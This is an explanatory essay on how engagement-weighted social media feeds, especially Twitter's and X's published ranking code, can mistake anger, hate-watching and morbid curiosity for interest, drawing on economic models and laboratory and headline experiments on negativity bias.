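# How engagement-trained recommenders mistake anger and morbid curiosity for interest

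## How a feed learns from clicks, replies and pauses

A social media feed is the scrolling column of posts that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X shows each user. Early feeds mostly showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Large platforms now mostly rely on recommender systems, software that picks a few dozen posts from a very large pool and orders them for each reader. These systems usually rank posts by expected engagement, a practice called engagement-based ranking. Engagement is any action on a post that the platform records, such as a like, reply, share, click, pause or view.

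Platforms infer interest from clicks, replies and pauses because scrolling produces this data automatically, and hardly anyone will fill in a questionnaire about every post. But people also click, reply and stare when a post enrages or disgusts them. A system that treats those reactions as interest will then show them more posts of the same kind.

### From the log to the ranking

Much of what outsiders know about the ranking step comes from Twitter (now X), which released a large part of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, analysed the code for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found the kind of design that most major platforms use.

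The process starts with a log of which user saw which post and what the user did next. Engineers train a machine-learning model on these records until it can estimate, for a new pairing of user and post, how likely each possible action is. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

or, in general, score = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the probability that this user takes action i on this post and wᵢ is the weight of that action. Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. Weights can be negative, so a post that the user will probably report sinks. With Twitter's 2023 weights, a 5 per cent chance of a reply added 0.675 to the score and a 20 per cent chance of a like only 0.10, in the worked example that ernests, in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, gives.

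The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. Platforms revise these weights often, which is why Twitter kept its own in a separate file outside the code. If the model predicts that a user will reply to an infuriating post, and the user does, the prediction was right. The mistake, if there is one, is in choosing a weight that treats the angry reply as something worth having more of.

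X's 2026 code gives a report a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, explains that these weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who already have. The common claim that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so their probabilities are tiny and need a large multiplier to have a noticeable effect.

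X's system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, scores them, and then adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75 per cent. The user's reactions to the resulting feed become new training data. Narayanan thinks this feedback loop is among the things that matter most for a feed's effects, and that published code cannot reveal it.

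### What the log holds and what it leaves out

Some of these traces are explicit feedback, a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as pressing "not interested" or answering a survey question. Most are implicit signals, behaviour that the user does not intend as feedback, such as pausing, continuing to watch or opening a comment thread. Dwell time, the time a post stays on screen before the user scrolls past, is the clearest example because it requires no action.

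Replies are hard to classify as explicit or implicit signals. Writing one is deliberate, but the writer is addressing another person and is seldom trying to tune a feed, so by this definition a reply is implicit. Narayanan uses "implicit" more narrowly, for passive actions like dwelling rather than active ones like replying or retweeting, so his warning about implicit actions refers to the passive kind.

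Psychologists describe feelings along two dimensions. Valence is whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and arousal is how strongly it activates a person. Delight and fury are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while contentment and gloom are both low in arousal. Arousal is plausibly what gets people to type, tap or stop scrolling. If so, a log of these actions contains a fair amount of information about arousal and very little about valence, though Facebook's angry-face reaction is a partial exception. Negative-arousal attention is attention held by an activating, unpleasant feeling such as anger, disgust or alarm, and it takes several everyday forms.

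Hate-watching is continuing to watch something partly because one dislikes it. A viewer who cannot stand a lifestyle influencer watches every video to the end, perhaps to have something to complain about with a friend. The platform records seconds watched and videos finished, as it would for a fan. If the viewer sends the friend a video, the platform also records a share.

The log records an angry reply simply as a reply, or as a reply that drew a response if the author answers back. Twitter's first published weights, in 2023, valued a reply that drew a response from the author at 75 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. Two strangers insulting each other would get the same weight as two friends making plans. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that "angry replies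 were causing people to see more of that content", in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. He added that X had since given a predicted reply extra weight when the post comes from a friend.

When a user scrolls onto footage of a car wreck, stops for nine seconds and moves on without tapping or commenting, the feed records only the dwell time. The user may have paused for the same reason drivers slow down to look at a crash. But the log would look the same if the user had been reading a long caption, waiting on a slow connection or had put the phone down, and most pauses probably have nothing to do with horror. Dwell time is therefore an equally noisy measure of interest and morbid curiosity.

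Any of these users could press "not interested" to show that the system had misread them. That button carries a heavy negative weight, so pressing it would lower the score, and Narayanan counted this in Twitter's favour. But this only works if people use the button. When someone winces, looks and scrolls on, the system records a pause and no negative signal to offset it.

### From Twitter's formula to X's code

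As far as Narayanan could tell, Twitter's 2023 formula did not predict whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling. He thought this was good because optimising for passive signals would amplify "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking", even if they would never retweet or respond to it. Amplifying a kind of post here means showing it more than a specified comparison feed would, usually the reverse-chronological one.

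The formula did include something close to dwell time. Twitter's notes on the ranking model described a "good click", one version of which was clicking into the conversation under a tweet and staying for at least two minutes. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from landian.news, reproduces an updated list in which that version has a weight of 10, twenty times that of a like. Opening a thread and staying there is much more deliberate than pausing while scrolling, but users can easily spend those two minutes watching people fight in the replies.

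Narayanan bases his warning on how the mechanism works and offers no measurements. He also assumes that active engagement is a better guide to what people want than passive attention. Bier's admission about replies makes that doubtful, at least for anger. Dwell time also has some value as a signal, because many people enjoy reading posts without ever tapping anything. If a ranking ignores their reading time, only the people who like, share and argue shape the feed.

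X went on to predict dwell. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released new code on 20 January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish updates every four weeks. The introductory document in *X algorithm*, the official repository from Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI), describes a single large neural network, adapted from the company's Grok chatbot model, that replaces the old hand-built features. The last step is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements. The predictions cover likes, replies, reposts, quotes, clicks, shares, follows and dwell, with "not interested", mute, block and report on the negative side. helloai's *x just open sourced its algorithm* counted 19 predictions in the larger May release, two of them about dwell: whether the user would stop at a post, and for how long.

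Neither release included the numbers that would show how much a pause counts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the January code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The working weights appeared only on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

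The table compares some of these weights with Twitter's. The 2023 figures come from landian.news. For August 2026, the positive weights for taps and replies come from Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), and the dwell and report figures come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The "not interested" figure comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, who goes through each release with the AI model Claude.

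| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 (updated list) | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |
| Staying with a post | 10, for clicking in and staying two minutes | 0.004 per second of dwell |

The columns belong to different models with different typical probabilities, so comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing them across columns. Even the 2023 figures changed after publication. The first version valued a reply at 27 retweets, and Twitter then halved that value.

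X's weight on dwell time is small, but it could move a ranking more than its size suggests, because every post a user sees collects some dwell and most collect no like. X gave the yes-or-no prediction of a pause a weight of zero and each expected second of dwell a weight of 0.004. At that rate, it takes 125 seconds to match the 0.5 that a certain like would add, but the model is hardly ever certain of a like. If it gives a post a 3 per cent chance of a like, that adds 0.015 to the score, while four seconds of expected dwell add 0.016, provided the model's output is in plain seconds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rightly cautions against treating such weights as an exchange rate, since the real contribution of each prediction depends on how much it varies across posts.

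In October 2026 Musk announced two changes meant to make X's feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The company is developing models that better predict viewing time and whether a user reads a post to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) described the effect on feeds as uncertain. Finishing a long post is probably better evidence of interest than stopping at it, but people also finish posts that anger them.

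The code from early December gives only modest rewards for lingering. In Mick's reading, clicking into a post and staying at least ten seconds earns 0.385, about half the like's new weight of 0.708, and a prediction of whether the user will finish a video has a weight of zero. The penalty for "Not interested" has grown to −55.72, but the weight of a like has grown faster, so the penalty now equals about 79 likes, down from about 86 in August.

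All of this describes published code. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, as saying that people outside the company can run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. Outsiders cannot confirm that the live site uses the same settings, though, and Mick found at least one switch missing from the public files.

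### Three senses of wanting

Whether a feed has made a mistake depends on what counts as wanting something. Suppose a man keeps a bowl of salted peanuts on his desk and empties it every afternoon. His behavior suggests that he wants peanuts, which economists call his revealed preference. When a colleague asks, he says he would rather have fruit. That is his stated preference, and he may have said it because fruit sounds better. Later he weighs the stomach aches against how much he looks forward to the peanuts, and settles on a small handful a day. That is his endorsed preference, what he would still want after reflection.

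A score based on likes, replies and viewing time estimates revealed preference. Surveys and "not interested" buttons measure stated preference, though people may give the answer that sounds respectable. Logs don't record endorsed preference, so researchers can only estimate it indirectly, for instance by asking people about particular posts or by changing their feeds and asking what they think afterwards.

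An unpleasant feeling while watching a video doesn't settle whether the viewer will be glad she watched it. A woman who stops at footage of a bombed street may hate watching it and, on reflection, be glad she did, because she wants to know what is happening there. She may also enjoy an hour of videos of people falling off boats and afterwards wish she had gone to bed.

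## Why behaviour alone cannot separate interest from anger

Suppose two things lead a person to act on a post. One is endorsed value, v, meaning how much the person would want to see such posts after thinking about it. The other is arousal, a. A simple way to combine the two is

P(engage) = sigmoid(v + a), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50 per cent, and larger numbers get closer to 100 per cent.

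Suppose a user likes a friend's photo of a bookshelf she has just built and feels calm about it (v = 1, a = 0). The sum is 1 and the chance of engagement is 73 per cent. The same user would rather not see a stranger's post sneering at the user's home town, but finds it enraging (v = −1, a = 3). The sum is 2 and the chance is 88 per cent, so a system that ranks by expected engagement puts the stranger's post above the friend's photo. These rates are invented and far too high for a real feed, but subtracting a constant from every sum would lower them without changing the order.

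Engineers can estimate P from a log of actions. If P is 88 per cent, they can calculate that v + a = 2, but they can't calculate v and a separately. A post the user calmly loves (v = 2, a = 0) would leave the same record as the sneer. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because a million extra observations would make the estimate of the sum more precise but give no information about how to split it.

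Engineers could measure arousal separately, perhaps with software that detects angry language. But arousal is the reader's reaction, and someone from the next town might find the sneer funny. Engineers could also look for actions that respond differently to value (v) and arousal (a). A like probably depends more on value than a reply does, and "not interested" should become more likely as value falls. If engineers knew how two such actions depend on v and a, they could solve for both, but they would have to learn this from something other than the counts of likes and replies.

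### A ranking example with Twitter's weights

Real feeds combine several actions, so the weight given to each one matters. The example below uses Twitter's 2023 weights. Li and Gao (2026) rebuild the formula with the same weights for likes and replies in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* In the example, post A is a friend's soup recipe and post B is a columnist's attack on the user's profession. The probabilities for each action are invented.

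| Predicted action | Weight | Chance for A | Adds to A | Chance for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.3% | −0.222 |
| Score | | | 0.08 | | 0.32 |

B scores well above A, although the user is ten times as likely to like A and six times as likely to reject B. B scores higher until its chance of negative feedback exceeds about 0.63 per cent.

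If half the people who see B wish they hadn't, B falls below A once about one in eighty of them presses "not interested". The penalty could therefore correct the error even if very few people use the button, as long as the system predicts those presses well.

X's August 2026 weights narrow the gap. With these weights, A scores 0.053 and B scores 0.075, and B loses its lead at a negative-feedback rate of about 0.35 per cent.

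According to Twitter's documentation, which ernests quotes, the company first chose weights so that each type of action would contribute about equally to the score on average. Replies originally got a large multiplier because they are rare, not because of a judgement about what people want. The company later adjusted the weights "to optimize for platform metrics". But a multiplier that suits the average post has a much bigger effect on a post like B, whose chance of a reply is eight times A's.

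Li and Gao read replies in nearly the opposite way. They class likes and retweets as fast reactions, and replies and quotes as slow, thoughtful ones, because a person who replies has to read the post, write a response and defend a position. As evidence, they compared posts with the same total engagement in a collection from the 2024 US election. Replies made up 46.4 per cent of the engagement on posts linking to high-credibility sites and 33.0 per cent on posts linking to low-credibility ones.

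This is a fair warning against treating every reply as a sign of anger. But it concerns the credibility of the linked site, not the mood of the person replying, and people can put a lot of effort into an insult. Li and Gao object to the weighted sum itself because it lets a post offset a lack of one reaction with more of another at a fixed rate. They propose lowering a post's score unless its predicted replies and quotes pass a threshold. In their simulation, this moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing engagement. In the example above, the same rule could hold back the soup recipe and let the columnist through.

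Outsiders can do this arithmetic only when a platform publishes its weights. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the company's 2025 release and found 30 ranking weights, all with a default of zero, while the values in use were stored outside the code. Bekavac and Mayer could therefore see which actions the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded. The system counted screenshots as a positive action, but people take screenshots of posts to mock them as well as to keep them.

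### Two selves and one session length

Anger is one of several reasons people may do what they don't endorse. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a general model of this problem, in which a platform is run to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. Any harm in the model therefore comes from mistaken inference, and would occur even if a charity ran the feed.

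The user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever post is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, so "benefit" in their model is close to endorsed preference.

Posts arrive one at a time. While the reflective self is interested, each post is worth v̄ on average, and viewing it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Each post also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next post without deciding whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after snacks that are hard to stop eating.

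A visit then has two stretches. During the first the user is getting something out of the feed, and it lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. During the second the reflective self has had enough but can't leave until a post fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. So:

expected posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

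If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self never opens the app. The table shows the calculation for three invented feeds with v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Expected posts | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that measures average session length cannot tell the absorbing feed from the moreish one, though users get four times as much benefit from the absorbing one. If the platform then raises p to make the moreish feed stickier, the average session grows by half and the user's benefit falls to zero. Any further increase in p makes the user quit, and engagement drops from 15 posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the value that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit. They connect this to people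 who quit "cold turkey" by deleting their accounts, often after being among the heaviest users.

More pull isn't always bad for the user, because a livelier science video may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. If v̄ starts at 3 and rises by 0.8p, with q still at 0.8, the benefit climbs from 10 to a peak of 11 at a visit of six posts. Up to that peak, a platform that pursues engagement also helps the user. Engagement then keeps rising until the visit reaches nearly 19 posts, where the benefit is zero.

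Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial content, the engaging content must be more moreish, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less per post, or both. The second case doesn't require any impulsiveness. An example is a long series of instructional videos where one short one would do. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement leaves users close to their best outcome.

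Whether a platform is helping or harming its users therefore depends on facts about its content that session length doesn't reveal. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that could:

- **Surveys after a visit.** If benefit rises with session length and then starts to fall, the content is valuable but very moreish. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, so the answers are better for checking a feed than for ranking each post.
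- **Intended time.** Asking people how long they meant to stay, and comparing that with how long they did stay, gives an estimate of the wasted stretch, p/(1 − p). Driving this gap to zero would be a poor goal, since people who never visit have no gap at all.
- **The number of visitors.** Long visits by a shrinking number of people suggest high pull and low benefit.
- **Breaks and autoplay.** A reminder to take a break makes little difference to someone still enjoying the feed, but a hooked user may leave. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

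Each of these depends on an assumption that engagement data cannot supply, such as how a break affects a hooked user. The model also fits anger only loosely. It describes people who stay too long, and p could represent the pull of a quarrel that someone can't leave. But it doesn't include single furious replies, changes in the user's tastes, or the effect of one post on the user's mood when reading the next.

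### Return visits as evidence of benefit

In this model, people with a given set of tastes either visit the platform or don't. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) let the rate of visits rise and fall, and use it to infer what each user gets from the platform. They assume that an impulsive pull brings people back soon or not at all, while real benefit brings them back over a longer period.

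They express this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The events here are visits, and the expected rate of new visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over past visits at times t′, and μ is the rate at which the user would come anyway. α₁ grows with how moreish the posts in a past visit were for this user, and α₂ with how useful they were. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly each effect fades, and the model requires β₁ to be larger.

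If the impulsive effect of a visit decays at a rate β₁ of 2 per day and the useful effect at a rate β₂ of 0.1 per day, then after three days about 0.25 per cent of the impulsive effect remains, against 74 per cent of the useful one. Someone who comes back on the third day is therefore probably not acting on impulse. With many visits and a record of what the user saw during each, statistical fitting can separate the two effects. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works under fairly mild conditions.

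Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, where recommending by estimated benefit left simulated users much better off than recommending by engagement. This shows that the mathematics works when the method's assumption is true, but anger may well make it false. The model fits an argument that draws someone back six times in one evening and is forgotten by the weekend, but it would wrongly count as benefit the visits of someone who has returned every week for two years to watch a lifestyle influencer they can't stand. Agarwal and colleagues also leave out long-term addictive use, in which people keep returning whatever their last visit was like.

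### What a rare button press can calibrate

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, instead used explicit feedback and real data. They used one action with a clear meaning to work out what other actions mean.

Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's automated notifications, the kind that tell a user that several friends have liked a post. They treated pressing "See less often" as the action with a clear meaning, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, in which the user's unobserved "value" influences nearly every recorded action. They fitted it to three days of data from millions of users.

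A simplified example with invented rates shows how the calibration works. Suppose people press the button on 2 per cent of the opened notifications they don't value and never on the ones they do. If they press it on 0.14 per cent of the notifications they replied to, then they didn't value 7 per cent of those notifications (0.14/2) and valued the other 93 per cent.

The real model produced a similar number. Starting from even odds, it estimated the chance that a user valued a notification at 0.652 after a click and 0.932 after a reply. The estimate was 0.802 if the user lingered for more than 6 seconds and 0.948 for more than 12 seconds. On this evidence, a reply is a strong sign of value, and a pause of more than 12 seconds is a slightly stronger one. Both would probably be weaker signs if anger and morbid curiosity drove much of either behaviour.

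Those figures are unreliable, however, because they depend on the network's assumption that, among people who open a notification they don't value, those who reply are as likely to press the button as those who don't. Someone busy arguing may never go back to the notifications tab, where the button is. If such people press it at a tenth of the usual rate, the invented figures above give 0.14/0.2, so 70 per cent of the replied-to notifications were unwanted, even though the data would look the same.

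Milli and colleagues also judged their model partly by whether it matched their expectations. One was that every action except opting out of notifications should make value more likely. An earlier version, which left out people's tendency to open a notification before rejecting it, put the chance of value at only 0.570 after a reply and 0.316 after a click. Adding that link was sensible, because people often need to look at something before they can dislike it. But this one change to the diagram raised the reply estimate to 0.932, so we can learn little from that estimate about how many replies are angry. Milli and colleagues recommend checking such estimates against surveys.

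### Two feedback loops

Mistaking anger for interest once results in one annoying post, but the mistake can grow if the feed learns from the reaction. For example, a user might reply to 4 per cent of enraging posts and 0.5 per cent of everything else. If a tenth of the user's feed is enraging, then in every thousand posts, the 100 enraging ones draw 4 replies and the other 900 draw 4.5. A tenth of the feed therefore produces 47 per cent of the replies.

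Suppose each new feed gives every kind of post the same share of space as it had of the replies to the previous feed. Enraging posts then rise from 10 per cent of the feed to 47 per cent after one round and 88 per cent after two. The user's endorsed value for these posts has not changed, and the calculation does not use it. Nikita Bier described a loop of this kind in his admission about angry replies on X.

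No large platform is known to divide its feed so crudely. Likes, negative feedback and limits on repeated authors all slow the loop, and people may get tired of arguing. The amount of randomness in the recommendations also matters. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a recommender that scores each item by the user's past likes and viewing and by the item's general popularity. One setting controls how closely it follows those scores, from recommending almost at random to always serving the highest-scoring item. A feed that nearly always served the highest-scoring item would rarely test whether an angry user might have preferred something calmer.

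Twitter's code also had a slower loop which, according to ernests, sorted users into interest clusters and updated them weekly from their engagement, so people drifted towards subjects they kept reacting to. The default setting's name begins with "FavBased", which suggests that it relied on likes, then called favourites, so ernests may be wrong to think that replies counted for far more than likes here.

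The other loop involves the people who write posts. A woodworker who usually gets three replies posts a rude remark about people who buy flat-pack furniture and gets two hundred. She can conclude that rude remarks do well without knowing the recommender's weights or meaning any harm. Other people study the weights deliberately. Bekavac and Mayer found that much of the commentary on X's 2025 code came from people trying to reverse-engineer it or get more reach, and ernests advises creators to "optimize for conversation" and to answer the replies they get.

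This loop also affects people who never respond to provocation. One user's angry replies mainly change which existing posts that user sees. But when creators change what they write, the recommender has more provocative posts, and perhaps fewer bookshelf posts, to choose from for everyone's feed. The extra provocative posts then give angry users more to reply to.

The strength of this push on creators is hard to work out from a ranking formula. In the soup example, B scored four times as high as A but wouldn't necessarily reach four times the audience. Arvind Narayanan made this point for the Knight First Amendment Institute about Twitter, which multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. The resulting gain in reach could have been smaller or larger, and only the company could measure it. Creators also have reasons to hold back, because rude posts can lose them followers, and a woodworker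 who sells shelves may not want angry replies from two hundred strangers.

### Anger that people would keep

Theory explains how a feed could go wrong, but not how often that happens, because the same equations would apply whether provocation caused one in a thousand of a platform's replies or one in three.

Comparing a ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one would help separate interest from anger, since both draw on the accounts a person chose to follow. But Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that this comparison cannot settle the question. If the ranked feed contains more emotional posts, it may be exploiting an automatic reaction, or the user may really prefer the more emotional posts from those accounts and have had no way to ask for them.

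People can endorse anger, just as they can endorse watching distressing news. A nurse may write a furious reply to a post about planned cuts to her hospital's night staff and be glad she saw it. If v = 1 and a = 1 for her, the sum is 2, the same as for the user whose town the stranger sneered at. The feed has the same record of both, so finding out how many angry users are like the nurse requires asking them.

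## Laboratory and headline experiments on attention to unpleasant material

In a laboratory, researchers can choose what people see and measure attention and feeling separately, which they can't do with a platform's log. In *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) showed television news to 1,156 people in 17 countries and recorded how their bodies responded.

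Each participant watched seven BBC reports in random order, wearing headphones and finger sensors. The sensors recorded heart rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats changes) and skin conductance, a common measure of arousal that rises with slight sweating. In one of the cheerful reports, a zoo released gorillas into the wild (Warren, 2019, *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market*). One of the grim ones covered a UN war crimes investigation.

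On average, both measures were higher during the negative reports. But Khan (2019) reports in *Why does so much news seem negative?* that about two in five participants showed no such bias or responded more to good news. In some countries the bias was not statistically significant. Nationality explained little of the variation between people.

Some of that variation seems to last. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the news choices of about 25,000 SmartNews app users for six months and found trait-like differences in how far people lean towards bad news. A recommender that learns from each user separately could pick up these differences, so the average bias is a poor guide to what will fill any one person's feed.

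Measurements of sweat and heartbeat show how aroused people are, but not whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. The participants also couldn't change the channel. Their responses therefore show that bad news arouses most people somewhat more than good news does, but not that they would have chosen to watch it or kept watching.

In *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, Trussler and Soroka (2013) let participants choose which political stories to read, in a task designed to hide that their choices were being studied. They also asked participants what kind of news they preferred. People tended to pick negative stories even when they said they wanted less negative news. Trussler and Soroka suspect that the pull is partly subconscious, but they also argue that it can be sensible, because someone with little time for politics may learn more from a story about a conflict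 or a failure than from one about things going as expected. If so, people may simply be describing their own preferences inaccurately.

### Choosing to look at violence

Morbid curiosity is curiosity about death, violence or harm. *Choosing the negative* (Oosterwijk, 2017) reports three experiments with students in Amsterdam that tested whether people act on this curiosity when they could easily avoid the material. In the first two, students saw two small pictures side by side for two seconds, chose one, and then saw it fill the screen for four seconds. In the third, they chose between short written descriptions, such as "firemen carry a dead woman" and "friends carry a smiling friend".

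The table shows how often students chose the disturbing picture. If they had no preference, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

| Disturbing picture | Alternative | Study 1 (50 students) | Study 2 (50) | Study 3 (73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in violent or deadly scenes | Neutral | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| People in violent or deadly scenes | Positive | – | 43% | 47% |
| Close-ups of injuries or corpses | Neutral | 43% | 36% | 35% |
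| Close-ups of injuries or corpses | Positive | – | 35% | 32% |
| Threatening animals or insects | Neutral | 35% | 39% | – |
| Threatening animals or insects | Positive | – | 30% | – |

Students preferred violent scenes involving other people to neutral pictures in all three studies, although the evidence in the second was weak. They did not prefer close-ups of injuries in any of the studies, but still chose them at least about a third of the time. Individuals again varied enormously, from students who never chose a disturbing picture to students who always did.

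Arousal alone can't explain this pattern. Earlier research had found similar arousal ratings for the three kinds of disturbing picture, yet in the first study students chose the violent scenes 62 per cent of the time and the animals only 35 per cent. Students who reported stronger arousal were no more likely to choose the pictures. Students who found the pictures more interesting did choose them more often, but they gave these ratings after choosing and may have been justifying their choices.

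Students who rated the violent scenes as more negative chose them about as often as students who rated them as less negative. Oosterwijk therefore connects morbid curiosity with "wanting", a pull towards something, rather than "liking", the pleasure of having it. But Oosterwijk didn't ask the students whether they were glad they had looked. The paper suggests several motives that a person might well endorse, such as learning how to handle danger, sympathy for victims, or a sense of duty to know about other people's suffering.

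The task also made disturbing pictures look more attractive than they would be in a feed. Students had to pick one of two pictures and couldn't scroll past both. The neutral pictures, which included people waiting at a bus stop and packing groceries, were weak competition. The preference for violence disappeared when the alternative was a family dinner or a day at the beach. But the positive pictures were also fairly mild, and Oosterwijk leaves open what would happen if the alternative to violence were extreme sports or erotic images. The students also knew beforehand that they might see shocking material, so the most squeamish had probably stayed away.

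A later brain-imaging study, *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, defends choice as the best measure of morbid curiosity. It argues that when people choose to look, they must expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. In this revealed-preference argument, the choice reflects a prediction, which may be wrong because people choose before they have seen the full picture, just as a user decides to open a video before knowing what is in it.

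### Looking time alongside liking

Anxiety can also lengthen dwell time. Oosterwijk gives the example of people with a spider phobia, who find it hard to look away from a picture of a spider.

Researchers can narrow down why people look at something for a long time by recording where they look and asking how they feel. The experiment in *Negativity Bias in Media Multitasking* used both methods with people who watched television news while tweets appeared on a tablet. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at the tweets, and they rated their feelings on a nine-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant.

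During cheerful news, participants spent 33 per cent of the time looking at negative tweets, compared with 26 per cent for positive ones. They rated pleasantness at 5.88 with negative tweets and 6.45 with either positive tweets or none. The negative tweets therefore seem to have made the cheerful news slightly less pleasant while drawing more attention. Self-reported arousal hardly differed, at 4.00 with negative tweets and 4.10 with positive ones.

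People looked longer at something that made them feel slightly worse, which is close to the behaviour a recommender would have to mistake for interest. But the effect depended on the setting. During grim news, participants looked at negative and positive tweets for almost the same share of the time (29 and 28 per cent) and felt equally bad with either. The ratings also covered the news and the tweets together, so it's unclear whether people disliked the particular tweets they looked at longest.

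### Thousands of headline tests at Upworthy

The laboratory studies involved small groups of people who knew that researchers were watching them. Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 and famous for its clickbait, ran much larger experiments in a natural setting. Its editors wrote several headlines for a story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks.

For *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues obtained 22,743 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. Many varied only the picture, so 12,448 remained after filtering. These contained 53,699 headlines, which visitors saw about 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times. The researchers registered their hypotheses before they received this part of the data, which kept them from choosing an analysis to suit the result.

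"Negativity drives online news consumption" used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words in headlines. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each additional positive word lowered it by about 1 per cent. These are relative changes. The average headline drew about 139 clicks per 10,000 views, so one more negative word added about three clicks.

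Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, a difference in clicks between two headlines for the same story must come from the headlines or from chance, but not necessarily from the negative word. In one of the tests that Robertson and colleagues print, a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work, with a boss who tries to silence them, had a click rate of 0.92 per cent, while one asking readers to spend 12 minutes supporting the troops had a rate of 0.21 per cent. Besides the negative word, the headlines differ in subject, tone and how much of the story they give away. Averaging over thousands of tests removes many such differences, but not those that usually accompany negative words. For example, if editors tended to be more specific when they wrote about something bad, part of the 2.3 per cent effect would come from that specificity.

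Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reported that 22 per cent of its tests may not have been properly randomised. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a cache that helped the site cope with heavy traffic had probably served everybody one headline for a while before switching to the next, so readers at different times of day would have seen different headlines. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

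Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025) checked the finding on the same data in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* and also found that negativity attracts clicks. But when they judged positivity by a headline's meaning instead of by counting words, positive headlines no longer lost clicks.

The more serious doubt is whether Upworthy resembles other platforms. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms and finds no average effect of negative language. The effect varied greatly between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained why.

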